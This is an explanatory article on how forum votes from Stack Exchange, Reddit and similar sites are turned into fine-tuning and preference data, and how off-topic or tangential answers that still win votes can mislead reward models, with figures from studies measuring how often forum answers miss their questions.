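# Mismatched question-answer pairs in community forum data and their effect on learned helpfulness

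## Forum threads, votes and the training data made from them

Developers who train AI models to answer questions take some of their training data from public forums: Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites, the largest of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers), Reddit and Quora. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) counts about 60.4 million questions and answers in Stack Overflow's public records as of January 2026. Readers vote answers up or down, and developers use an answer's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as a proxy for its helpfulness, which they would otherwise have to pay people to judge.

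Votes are an imperfect measure of helpfulness because they record that readers liked a post, even if it did nothing for the person who asked. Some replies answer a different question or only touch on the one asked, and some of these still collect votes. Training data made from such threads can have two separate faults, which people easily confuse. The data may contain upvoted answers that miss their question, so that a model learns to copy or reward them. It may also lack examples that would teach a model to reject a good answer to a different question. Deleting the mismatched answers would not supply these examples, so a dataset with no mismatched answers can still have the second fault.

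### One thread, three replies

In an invented thread on a cooking forum, a user asks, "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. Is it dead, or can I save it?" The correct reply, with 4 net votes, says that the starter is hungry, not dead, and that feeding it twice a day for a few days will clear the smell. Another reply, with 90 votes, jokes that the starter is getting ready for a date. The third, with 30 votes, is a careful recipe for making a starter from scratch, with weights, temperatures and a day-by-day schedule. It would be a good answer to "How do I make a sourdough starter?", but it doesn't answer the user's question.

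A *mismatched pair* is a question stored with an answer that does not address it, however good the answer is on its own. In this thread, the question forms one mismatched pair with the joke and another with the recipe. The joke is an *off-topic answer*, meaning a mismatched answer that is about another subject or is not an answer at all, such as a thank-you. The recipe is a *tangential answer*, which is about the right subject but does not answer the question. Recipes like this are harder to catch than jokes because they share most of their vocabulary with the question, are accurate, and will be useful to many visitors to the page.

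If another reply had said "That smell is mould. Throw it out", it would have been a wrong answer, and following it would have meant throwing away a healthy starter. But the pair would not have been mismatched, because the reply addresses the question. A checker has to know something about sourdough to catch this error, but only has to read the question and the reply to catch the recipe. A small change can turn a mismatch into a wrong answer. If the recipe had opened with "It's dead, start again like this", the same text would have addressed the question, though falsely.

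This usage fits what developers say they want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic on training with forum votes, says that a helpful AI should visibly try to do the task or answer the question it was given. The mould reply is at least an attempt to answer the question, unlike the joke and the recipe, which have 120 votes between them.

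### From the thread to training records

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly picking one piece and adding it to the text. Developers first train it on a very large general collection of writing, which makes it good at continuing text but not especially reliable at answering questions. They then often apply *supervised fine-tuning*, which shows the model a question (the *prompt*, or text it has to respond to) followed by an answer, and adjusts the model to make that answer more probable after that question. *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, explains that the objective is still next-word prediction, but on more suitable text. This objective doesn't distinguish better answers from worse ones, so the model is trained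 to imitate every answer in the set.

Dataset builders usually make such a set from a forum by keeping each question with its top-voted answer. For the sourdough thread, this gives a single record that wrongly pairs the question with the joke. If they removed jokes first, the top answer would be the recipe, and the record would still be wrong.

The other standard method keeps more of the thread. A *preference pair* consists of two answers to one question, one of them marked as better, and here the mark comes from the votes. Three replies make three pairs:

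- The joke (90) beats the correct answer (4). This is wrong.
- The recipe (30) beats the correct answer (4). This is wrong too.
- The joke (90) beats the recipe (30). Neither addresses the question, so the label may be a fair record of what readers enjoyed, but it holds no information about which reply helped the asker.

The correct answer loses every comparison it enters.

Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model* (called a *preference model* in some papers, including Anthropic's), which takes a question and an answer and outputs a score meant to predict human preference. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to produce a single number instead of the next word. The language model being trained then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of human judges, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model has learned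 the wrong preference, the language model therefore learns it too.

The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(q, A) for the score of answer A to question q. The probability that people prefer A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(q, A) − r(q, B))))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 2.2 points more than B, exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, and 1 divided by 1.11 is about 0.90, so the model predicts that people prefer A nine times in ten.

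Training tries to minimize the *Bradley-Terry loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer marked as better. Suppose a reward model scores the correct sourdough answer at 1.2 and the joke at −1.0. The gap of 2.2 means the model gives the correct answer a 90% probability of being better and the joke 10%. Because the votes mark the joke as better, the loss is about 2.3, whereas the opposite label would have given about 0.1. Training reduces the loss by pushing the joke's score up relative to the correct answer's, which makes the model's scores for this thread less accurate.

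The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the result, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, says people use the formula because it gives a simple loss, and cautions against expecting it to capture every reason why preferences vary. The plain version also doesn't use the size of the vote margin, so a pair with 90 votes against 4 and a pair with 5 against 4 produce the same label.

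Both answers in such a pair come from the same thread. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue that a model trained on votes alone would never have been trained on an off-topic answer, since everything posted under a question is more or less relevant to it. They also point out that votes are noisy. Given the joke, their claim about relevance seems a little too strong, but they are right about the important gap, which is that the pairs never compare answers from different threads. For example, no pair from the sourdough thread marks a popular reply about cleaning cast iron as worse than the correct answer.

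### The main forum datasets

The datasets that made these methods common date from 2019 to 2023. Their builders chose different rules for turning votes into records, but none of those rules fixes the problem with the sourdough thread.

The oldest of these datasets, *ELI5*, was built for fine-tuning and evaluation. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected its 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit (a *subreddit*) where people ask for explanations that a five-year-old could follow. They kept a question only if it and at least one of its answers had a score of 2 or higher, because that score shows that somebody other than the author read the thread and found it acceptable. They used the highest-scoring answer as the reference, the text that a model should learn to produce and against which they measured its output. In 63% of threads, at least one other answer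 also passed the threshold, and they noted that including these answers could double the training data. Under their rule, the sourdough question would be included with the joke as its reference answer.

Askell and colleagues wanted far more preference pairs than paid raters could supply. They added a stage they called preference model pretraining, in which the reward model trains on millions of public comparisons before training on a small, expensive set of human judgements. They scored each Stack Exchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding to the nearest whole number, and adding 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote count got −1. They then sampled two answers with different scores from each question, skipping questions that had no such pair. This produced 5.8 million training pairs.

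The logarithm compresses large vote counts, and the bonus gives the asker a say, but the bonus is much too small to correct the ranking on the sourdough thread. The correct answer scores 2, or 3 if the asker accepts it, while the recipe scores 5 and the joke 7. An extra point corresponds to roughly a doubling of votes, so the asker's acceptance can lift an answer past a rival with somewhat more votes, but not past one with seven times as many.

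For Reddit, Askell and colleagues paired comment sequences from the same post that differed only in the final comment, and marked the sequence whose final comment had more upvotes as better. This produced 1.1 million training pairs. To keep out poor or irrelevant data, they removed deleted comments and bots and used only subreddits they trusted. These include askscience and AskHistorians, but also Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting, where posts need not ask a question. Choosing subreddits filters by community, so it does not separate a mismatched answer from a correct one in the same thread.

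The researchers also found that the reward model learned better from later data if they first split every ranked pair into two comparisons. In one, the better answer labeled GOOD beats the same answer labeled BAD. In the other, the worse answer labeled BAD beats the same answer labeled GOOD. On average, this raised accuracy after later fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs of new data and by about 2 points with 5,000. The split changes little for a mismatched pair. If a joke was ranked above a correct answer, the joke now counts as GOOD and the correct answer as BAD.

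Stanford's Human Preferences Dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built from Reddit, addresses a different weakness of votes, which is that early comments get more exposure and so tend to collect more of them. SHP uses a pair of comments only if the higher-scoring one came later, since it then scored higher despite less exposure. (The numbered selection rule on the dataset's card reverses this order, but the introduction and the stored time differences, which are never negative, show that the higher-scoring comment is the later one.) The dataset contains 385,000 preferences from 18 subreddits, which the team picked because they had at least 100,000 subscribers, posts there normally pose a question or an instruction, and readers value replies for being helpful. A post needs a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2. The team also excluded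 edited posts and comments by moderators, by deleted users or by the person who asked.

None of these conditions requires a comment to address the post. If the sourdough question scores 10 or more, the order in which the comments were posted determines which pairs are kept. Both of the joke's pairs are dropped if it came first, because its lead might be due to exposure, and kept if it came last. The recipe beats the correct answer if it was posted later. The card also suggests training on pairs with a large ratio between the scores, such as 2 or more, because these give a stronger signal. The ratios in the thread are 22.5, 7.5 and 3, so this filter would keep all three pairs. Stanford's team found that the filter raised accuracy on most of the test data for its cooking subreddit, but accuracy there means agreement with the votes, so a model that predicted the joke's victory would count as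 correct.

The team extended the collection to 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, 70 from Reddit and 59 from Stack Exchange, under the name *SHP-2*. The sample record in its description appears to contain a real mismatched pair. A user who has tried tweezers asks for the best way to take apart about ten pounds of raspberries, down to the individual seeds. One reply, with a score of 340, suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other, with a score of 166, says that raspberry juice stains fade within weeks and hopes that "she" gets nice photos of the ones on her dress. The question links to a picture that might conceivably explain the dress, but nothing in the stored text does. The label in this record is correct because the enzyme reply scored higher, but the stain reply would have been labeled the preferred answer if it had been paired with an earlier comment that had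 fewer points.

Many developers outside the large companies have used *StackExchange Paired*, a processed version of an earlier collection of Stack Exchange data. It has between 10 and 100 million rows and uses the simplest rule, pairing a better-rated answer with a worse-rated one and taking at most 10 pairs from any question. All three sourdough pairs would fit within that limit. In a demonstration using Stack Exchange data, Hugging Face fine-tuned a language model on part of the data and then trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs ranked by answer score. When the same source is used for both steps, a mismatched answer can do harm first as text to imitate and again as the preferred answer in a comparison.

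Forum votes are still used in training. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. *LLUMI* (2026), a project on writing assistance for mental health support, uses Reddit comment scores to choose fine-tuning examples and to build a set of 4,390 preference pairs. Models are also trained on rewritten forum material. In *Olmo 3* (2025), synthetic question-and-answer data called "Reddit To Flashcards" makes up 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens (word pieces) in the training stage after general pretraining.

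## How an answer misses its question and still collects votes

The joke and the recipe in the sourdough thread never answered the question. Other answers fit at first but stop fitting when someone changes the question or a dataset builder stores the thread badly, yet they keep their votes.

### Mismatches that arise on the forum

The simplest cause is editing. Suppose a user asks how long to bake a loaf, gets the reply "45 minutes at 230 °C", and then rewrites the question to ask why the crust burns. The reply was good when people voted for it, but the page now shows it under a different question. Stack Exchange keeps earlier versions of its questions, but a dataset with only the current text omits them. Stanford's SHP-2 dataset guards against this by excluding edited Reddit posts and including an edited Stack Exchange question only if the edit came before the answers.

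Forums also get the same question many times, and moderators sometimes merge two copies, which moves the answers from one page to the other. *A Survey of Community Question Answering* (Patra, 2017) gives an example of two questions a moderator could safely merge, one about India's most populous state and the other about the state with the highest population. A question about the most *densely* populated state looks almost the same, but its answer is Bihar, not Uttar Pradesh. If a moderator merged it with the others, an explanation of Bihar's density would become a tangential answer and keep its votes, while a reply that only said "Bihar" would become wrong. Stack Exchange moderators more often close the duplicate and link it to the original, which leaves the answers where they were.

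Some replies respond to another commenter rather than the question. Under the sourdough question, "Mine did that too until I switched to rye" makes sense only below the comment that prompted it. Reddit lets users reply to any comment. Stack Exchange has a separate place for comments, but newcomers can post answers before they earn the right to comment on other people's posts, so some post their comments as answers.

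Jokes are the most familiar kind of answer that collects votes without addressing the question. Patra notes that memes and sarcastic one-liners often get many upvotes this way, though the survey gives no count.

Finally, people answer the problem they think the asker really has. Suppose somebody asks which cleaning product will get the smell of nail varnish remover out of a sourdough jar, and a reply explains that the smell comes from a starter that needs feeding. Programmers call this an XY problem: a person wants X, decides that Y is the way to get it, and asks only about Y. If there is a live starter in the jar, this may be the most helpful reply in the thread, and deleting it because it doesn't name a cleaning product would make the data worse. If the asker emptied the jar last week and wants to keep jam in it, the reply is a tangential answer. The question and the reply may not contain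 enough information to tell which. A later comment from the asker, such as "that fixed it", would settle the matter, but a record made of one question and one or two answers doesn't include later comments.

### Mismatches that data processing creates

A dataset builder can also mismatch a question and answer that fit together on the forum. Voters saw the intact thread, so their votes fairly judge the original exchange, not the altered version in the dataset. Forum moderators and voters can't catch these mismatches because they exist only in the dataset.

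Many forum questions have a short title and a longer body. If the title is "Is it dead?" and only the body mentions sourdough, a dataset builder who keeps only the titles will pair "Is it dead?" with instructions for feeding a starter. Cutting long posts to fit a model's input limit can have the same effect. Stanford's instructions for SHP-2 recommend keeping each input under 512 tokens by shortening the post and never the comments, so only the question loses details. Cutting answers is also risky, because a reply that spends three paragraphs on yeast before telling the asker to feed the starter may lose that advice.

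Other mismatches come from lost images, links and quotations. SHP-2 keeps the text of links in Reddit comments but removes the addresses, so "This guide covers it" no longer leads to the guide. The missing picture in SHP-2's raspberry record may be another such case. Reddit users also often quote a line before responding to it. If a cleaning script deletes quoted lines, readers can't tell what "No, only with rye flour" is answering.

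Each Reddit comment also includes the identifier of its parent, the post or comment it responds to. A builder who ignores these identifiers and attaches every comment to the post turns whole conversations into answers. "Thanks, that worked!" then becomes an off-topic answer to the sourdough question. Matching the identifiers incorrectly can be worse, because it can pair a question with answers from another thread. The comment sequences that Askell and colleagues compared keep each reply with the remark that prompted it, so they don't turn conversations into answers.

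### Early votes, page order and length

Votes depend partly on things unrelated to an answer's quality, so voters don't reliably push mismatches that arise on the forum to the bottom of the page, where they would do less harm.

An answer can also collect votes because of the score it already has. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this with a randomized experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months they altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. They chose which comments to boost at random, so the boosted comments were no better on average than the rest. A boost made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. Readers corrected artificially low ratings, however, so an undeserved early upvote seems to do more lasting damage to the ranking than an undeserved downvote. Part of the effect came from more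 people voting, and part from people changing their opinion.

Stack Exchange also lists answers by score, and readers favor what they see first. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, measured this using a change the site made in August 2009, when it began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. They compared about 200,000 votes on Stack Overflow from before the change with 2.8 million from after it, looking at cases where two answers were tied. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. With 15 answers on the page, its chance was about 45% instead of 35%.

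They also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick the most correct answer to questions from a Stack Exchange site for English learners. Each worker saw the answers in a random order, and some also saw invented scores, with the highest at the top. In the group that saw scores, the upper of two answers got 58% of the choices, and the upper four of eight got 68%. Once the researchers accounted for position, the size of the invented score made no significant difference. This appears to conflict with Muchnik and colleagues' findings, but the experiment couldn't fully separate the effects of score and position because the highest score was always at the top. Workers who saw two answers and no scores preferred the lower one, which remains unexplained.

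An answer's length relative to the other answers matters too. Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, analyzed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities to see which features of an answer best predicted votes for it. Two of the strongest were its position on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question, and both became more important as the number of answers grew. Word count by itself had a slightly negative effect, so readers seem to be drawn to answers that take up more of the page than the others, rather than to long answers as such. The researchers couldn't rule out that such answers are also better. Still, the sourdough recipe, with its weights and day-by-day schedule, would fill most of a page on which the correct answer takes two sentences.

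The effect of early votes is hard to estimate from ordinary voting records because good answers also tend to attract early votes. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to address this with an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that changes the suspected cause but affects the outcome in no other way. They used how promptly an answer arrived compared with its rivals. Prompt answers have more time to gather early votes and climb the page, but promptness alone shouldn't make later readers like the text more. They studied three Stack Exchange sites, on English, mathematics and computer use, and counted the first 5% of votes on a question's answers as early. Compared with the instrumental-variable estimates, ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the effect of position by a factor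 of up to 1.9. Both effects were still significant on all three sites when estimated with the instrumental variable.

The assumption about promptness is the weak point. Burghardt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first answers on Stack Overflow tend to come from users with higher reputations, so prompt answers may simply be better. Dev and colleagues adjusted for reputation but admit that reputation is a poor stand-in for expertise. They also found that answers from users with gold badges, a rare award shown next to the user's name, get more votes because of the badge. An experienced user who misreads a question therefore has an advantage in votes over a newcomer who reads it properly.

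This could help the sourdough joke, which takes seconds to write, less time than a diagnosis. The joke may well arrive first, collect the first votes and be at the top when most readers come. But none of these studies sorted answers by whether they addressed the question, so it is unclear how often mismatched answers benefit more than correct ones.

### What voters reward

The randomized boost and the change in page order had effects of about 30% or less, whereas the sourdough joke has more than 22 times as many votes as the correct answer. A gap that large probably means readers liked the joke more, although small advantages can compound. Most voters didn't ask the question, and few of them have a smelly starter. A visitor who came to learn how to make a starter has good reason to upvote the recipe.

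Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined what people reward in seven preference datasets, including the Reddit votes in SHP. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks complex numerical data into a few features people can interpret, to find how the two responses in a pair tend to differ. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. On Reddit, offering anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance raised the win rate by 10 percentage points. A definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points, informal language by 7, and a witty joke or one-liner in place of advice by 3.

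Three points is a small effect, and these are correlations. But a good measure of helpfulness would heavily penalize a joke given in place of advice, and Reddit votes apparently don't. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared chatbot responses, flippant jokes lowered the win rate. The features also come from the responses alone, so the method can pick out a joke but would have trouble noticing that a good recipe answers a different question.

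Some people may vote on answers they haven't read properly. Dev and colleagues cite research by Glenski and co-workers, who found that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. The same group built an online game to collect independent judgements of 400 pairs of images, and found that Reddit scores were poor predictors of which image people preferred. Neither result transfers directly to forum answers, since a reader can hardly avoid reading a short reply before voting on it, although a longer answer, such as a detailed recipe, is easier to upvote after a glance.

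### What moderation, downvotes and acceptance catch

Votes are nevertheless far from random. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Burghardt and colleagues averaged each answer's popularity over all the positions where it appeared. Largely the same answers were popular whether workers saw two answers or eight, with correlations of 0.58 when scores were hidden and 0.74 when they were visible. The workers were told to choose the most correct answer, so this suggests that people can agree on quality once the effect of page order is averaged out. Movva and colleagues also found that direct, on-topic responses tend to win across the datasets they studied.

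Stack Exchange also removes much of the worst material. Its moderators delete posts that are argumentative or likely to start a discussion, users can vote irrelevant answers down, and voting requires some reputation on the site. Stanford's team set lower vote thresholds for Stack Exchange than for Reddit because it trusted this moderation. But moderation works best against off-topic answers. A moderator can easily see that a thank-you isn't an answer, but the sourdough recipe breaks no rule, and visitors who find it useful won't vote it down.

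On Stack Exchange, the asker can accept one answer, and is better placed than anyone to know whether a reply helped. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers accepted an answer 59% of the time in both technical and non-technical communities. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. They concluded that highly voted answers may still be the better standard of quality, because askers relied even more than voters on page order and relative length. The two signals also aren't independent, because voters became more likely to choose an answer once the asker had accepted it.

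Acceptance is probably more useful for catching mismatched answers than this suggests. Page order may sway an asker who is choosing between two plausible answers, but it is less likely to make someone with a smelly starter accept a joke answer.

### Correcting for timing

Dataset builders can try to correct for when each answer appeared. SHP, for example, keeps a pair only if the higher-scoring comment came later. The first comment in a thread can therefore appear only as the worse one, because nothing came before it. If that comment is correct and readers rank it highest, it produces no pairs.

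The rule also treats posting time as a measure of exposure. But a comment posted one minute after another has had almost the same exposure, and a late comment that reaches the top of the page may get more readers from then on than older comments below it. Stanford's team also acknowledges that Reddit shows the scores to voters. The labels may therefore differ from what people would choose if they voted independently.

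Counting views would be more direct on sites that report them. *Promotion of Answer Value Measurement With Domain Effects in Community Question Answering* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes three Quora answers to a question about the best places to visit. The first had 14,200 views and 128 upvotes, the second 1,700 views and 40 upvotes, and the third 162 views and 2 upvotes. The researchers consider both the first and third answers good, and explain the gap between them by the first's much earlier date. To correct for this, their ranking model combines a score for how well the text matches the question with the time since posting.

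Dividing upvotes by views gives a different ranking. The three answers received about 0.9, 2.4 and 1.2 upvotes per hundred views, so the second, which Jin and colleagues call bland, ranks first. These rates can also mislead, since two upvotes are too few to judge by and early readers may vote more readily than people who arrive later from a search engine. Builders can't calculate such rates from Stack Exchange's public data, which counts views per question and not per answer.

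The scoring formula that Askell and colleagues used gives some protection against herding, perhaps by accident. A 25% increase in upvotes, the effect found in the news site experiment, adds at most 0.32 to the base-2 logarithm, so after rounding it raises an answer's score by at most one level. That can turn a tie into a preference or a narrow loss into a tie, but it can't reverse a label.

Dev and colleagues suggest adjusting scores after the fact, using estimates of each bias. But the estimates vary a lot between communities. The effect of position was more than twice as large on the computer-use site as on the mathematics site, so one correction for all 59 Stack Exchange subject areas in SHP-2 would be wrong for many of them. They also propose hiding scores until people have voted, delaying voting, or showing answers in random order. Only the forums could make these changes, and only for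 new threads.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the preferences readers would have had if they had seen every answer equally often, and in the sourdough thread they might still have preferred the joke.

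## How often answers miss the question: what has been measured

To find out how often answers miss their questions, people have to read and judge the answers, because votes can't show this. Researchers have done so for Qatar Living, Reddit, Yahoo Answers and Stack Exchange, mostly to build test data for search or summarization software rather than to check training sets. Their figures vary from about 10% to 77%, largely because the studies counted different things.

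### Comments on a chatty forum

Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues (2015), in *SemEval-2015 Task 3*, collected judgements of comments on Qatar Living, a lightly moderated forum about life in Qatar. The data was for a competition in which research teams tested software for picking out good answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled 20,162 comments from 3,229 threads as good (definitely relevant to the question), potentially useful (for example, it might teach the asker something about the subject) or bad. Three to five people judged each comment, and the majority decided. About 49% of the comments were good, 10% potentially useful and 41% bad. More than half of the bad ones were dialogue between users.

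Even labels this broad are hard to apply. In the paper's sample thread, a user asks whether the restaurant MarryBrown has another branch, because parking near the usual one is difficult. Two commenters describe visits to the Najma branch. One found it had run out of gravy, and the other had been there the night before and thought it was awful. The asker could learn from either comment that there is a branch in Najma, but the judges labeled the first good and the second bad.

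*SemEval-2016 Task 3* (Nakov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2016) used more precise definitions the following year. A comment was good if any part of it directly answered at least one of the user's questions, potentially useful if it answered none of them but contained information that might help, and bad otherwise. The paper's examples of bad comments include thank-yous, jokes, insults and remarks to other users. Of 23,610 newly labeled comments, 37% were good, 17% potentially useful and 46% bad.

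These labels are close to the distinction between tangential and off-topic answers. They also describe how well an answer fits the question, regardless of whether it is true, so the false reply about mould in the sourdough thread would count as good.

The organizers selected comments differently in 2015 and 2016, so the drop from 49% to 37% good doesn't mean that the forum got worse. The 2015 threads had about six comments on average. In 2016 the organizers used only threads with at least ten comments and labeled the first ten, and long threads probably contain more chat. They also kept every comment in 2016, whereas in 2015 they had thrown out those on which the judges tied.

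Agreement between judges in 2016 was 82% on the training data, 89% on the development data and 79% on the test data. One part of the training data is noisier than the rest because the layout confused the judges. They had to rate comments against both the question that started the thread and a similar question from elsewhere, and they often rated a comment against the wrong one.

### Answers on Reddit and Yahoo

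ELI5, the dataset of simple explanations from Reddit, is closer to what developers train on. Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, wanted to study how people structure long answers, and first had crowd workers weed out unsuitable question-answer pairs. The workers rejected 19% of 1,035 ELI5 pairs, but a pair could fail for any of four reasons, and only one of these is a mismatch. In 10% of pairs, the reply contained no valid answer to the question. In 10%, it disputed an assumption in the question without going on to answer it. Another 4% of questions asked several things at once and 1% made no sense. (Some pairs failed for more than one reason, so these add up to more than 19%.)

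A reply that disputes an assumption can be what the asker needs. One user asked why drinking from puddles made him sick but not his dog, and the reply explained that dogs can get sick from dirty water too. Such replies address the question and shouldn't count as mismatched, so the figure to use from this study is 10%, or about 8% to 12% allowing for sampling error.

Even so, 10% may be too low for ELI5 as a whole, because Xu and colleagues left out answers with fewer than three sentences or more than fifteen. This removed 42% of the ELI5 answers, including any one-line jokes. The instructions to workers give an example of a reply with no valid answer, which just meets the minimum length with three very short sentences. Asked why people can't tickle themselves, a user says that he can and wonders if he is a mutant.

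Xu and colleagues also had workers check 100 answers that trained, paid writers had written for other ELI5 questions using a search engine. Only 1% contained no valid answer. Most of the questions are evidently answerable, so the higher rate on Reddit seems to come from how people reply there. A system built for ELI5 questions did much worse than either group, with no valid answer in 39% of 193 responses. Nothing in the study links this to mismatched training data.

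The workers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51 before extra judgements on disputed pairs and 0.70 after. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. The correction matters most when mismatches are rare. If two judges each reject 10% of pairs at random, they still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²), but their kappa is 0. On Qatar Living, the labels are spread more evenly, so chance agreement is only about 37% and 82% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.7.

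*ANTIQUE* (Hashemi and Zamani, 2019) reports grades for 34,011 question-answer pairs from Yahoo Answers, a general question-and-answer site that closed in 2021. Three workers graded each pair on a four-level scale. The top grade, for reasonable and convincing answers, went to 38% of pairs, and 27% got the next grade, for possible answers that weren't convincing enough. The second-lowest grade, which 26% got, covers both replies that don't answer the question and replies that answer it unreasonably. The remaining 9% were completely out of context or made no sense.

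The rate of mismatch could therefore be from about 9% to 34%, depending on how many replies with the second-lowest grade were tangential rather than poor answers to the right question. The workers also didn't grade the answer each asker chose as best, and including those answers would presumably have lowered the rate.

The 6,589 pairs in the test set complicate the count further because they include answers that search software had fetched from other questions. Hashemi and Zamani give the grades only for the whole collection, in which 11,668 pairs got one of the two lowest grades. If every test pair was among these, so were 5,079 of the 27,422 training pairs, or 19%; if no test pair was, the training figure would be 43%. So at least about a fifth of the replies that people had posted under these questions, leaving aside the askers' favorites, were mismatched or unreasonable.

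More recent work has reused these grades. For example, *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) compares language models with human judges on datasets including *ANTIQUE*, but it includes no new audit of forum answers.

### Answers borrowed from similar questions

Two of these projects also measured how often an answer to one question fits another. For Qatar Living, the organizers searched Google for forum threads similar to each of 387 questions, and had judges rate the comments in those threads against the original question. Of 38,690 comments, 10% were good, 9% potentially useful and 81% bad. For Yahoo Answers, Hashemi and Zamani had workers grade the ten answers that a keyword search ranked highest for each of 100 questions. Only 13.7% of the answers got one of the top two grades.

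These figures matter for the second fault in forum data, its lack of examples that teach a model to reject a good answer to a different question. A developer can create such examples by taking answers from similar questions and marking them as wrong. If the Qatar Living and Yahoo figures are typical, about one in ten to one in seven of those labels would be mistaken, because the borrowed answer does fit. Keeping every mismatched reply that people posted is not a substitute, since many of those are chat or jokes and few are careful answers to another question.

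### Stack Exchange

*AnswerSumm* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) collected judgements of individual sentences rather than whole answers on Stack Exchange. Ten professional linguists worked through 4,631 threads from 38 non-technical forums and marked each sentence that was useful for answering the question. The average thread had 6.4 answers and 40.3 sentences, and the linguists marked 9.2 of those sentences, or 23%.

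The other 77% is not a rate of mismatch, because the linguists were told to reject any sentence that made no sense by itself. "Do this twice a day" would fail even in a perfect answer about sourdough. Good answers also contain many sentences that don't answer the question. In the ELI5 answers that passed Xu and colleagues' check, 18% of sentences gave background or related information that nobody had asked for, and another 10% did things like name a source or complain about other replies. Fabbri and colleagues' linguists were also choosing material for a summary, which averaged 47 words, and this may have made them selective. Agreement between them was low, with a kappa of 0.25. Counting the answers in which they marked no sentences would give a better idea of how many answers miss the question.

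The threads aren't typical of Stack Exchange either. Fabbri and colleagues used only answers with net votes of zero or more, and only threads with at least four answers and a moderate amount of text. About 8,000 out of 870,000 threads qualified.

Stack Exchange's own figures are counts of flags. Users can flag a post as "not an answer". *What is the "not an answer" flag and what is its purpose?*, on the network's discussion site, explains that this normally sends the post to a queue where members with editing privileges review it. Moderators can step in after 15 minutes on most sites and after an hour on Stack Overflow. Volunteers on Stack Overflow also built a bot, Natty, to find these posts. According to Stack Overflow (2019), Natty helped detect more than 150,000 non-answers in its first three years. Of the flags it raised automatically, almost 17,000 proved helpful and five didn't.

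Natty's automatic flags are thus almost always right, but their accuracy doesn't show how many non-answers it misses. Converting 150,000 into a rate would require the number of answers users posted over the same three years and the number of non-answers nobody noticed. The flag, like moderation in general, is also better suited to off-topic answers than to tangential ones.

Rosset and colleagues think mismatches are rare on Stack Exchange, but they give no count. When their reward model trained only on votes gave poor scores, they believed one cause was a lack of "meaningfully irrelevant answers" in Stack Exchange posts.

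They may well be right. The 77% is no evidence against them, because most sentences could fail Fabbri and colleagues' test even in a thread where every answer fits the question. Natty's 150,000 non-answers are no evidence against them either, if "meaningfully irrelevant" refers to proper answers to some other question and not to thank-yous. Mismatches are clearly common on Qatar Living, and they are not rare on ELI5 or Yahoo Answers. But those sites have looser rules than Stack Exchange, so applying their mismatch rates to Stack Exchange would be a guess.

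### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Site | Unit counted | Definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakov and colleagues, 2015 | Qatar Living | 20,162 comments | Bad or irrelevant, including dialogue | 41%, plus 10% only potentially useful |
| Nakov and colleagues, 2016 | Qatar Living | 23,610 comments, the first ten in long threads | Answers nothing the user asked and gives no useful information | 46%, plus 17% only potentially useful |
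| Xu and colleagues | Reddit (ELI5) | 1,035 answers of 3 to 15 sentences | No valid answer to the question | 10% |
| Hashemi and Zamani | Yahoo Answers | 34,011 question-answer pairs, some with answers from other questions | Out of context or senseless | 9%, plus 26% that don't answer or are unreasonable |
| Fabbri and colleagues | Stack Exchange | Sentences in 4,631 threads | Not useful for answering, or unclear when read alone | 77% |
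| Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow | Posts that a bot helped detect | Not an answer | More than 150,000 in three years; no rate |

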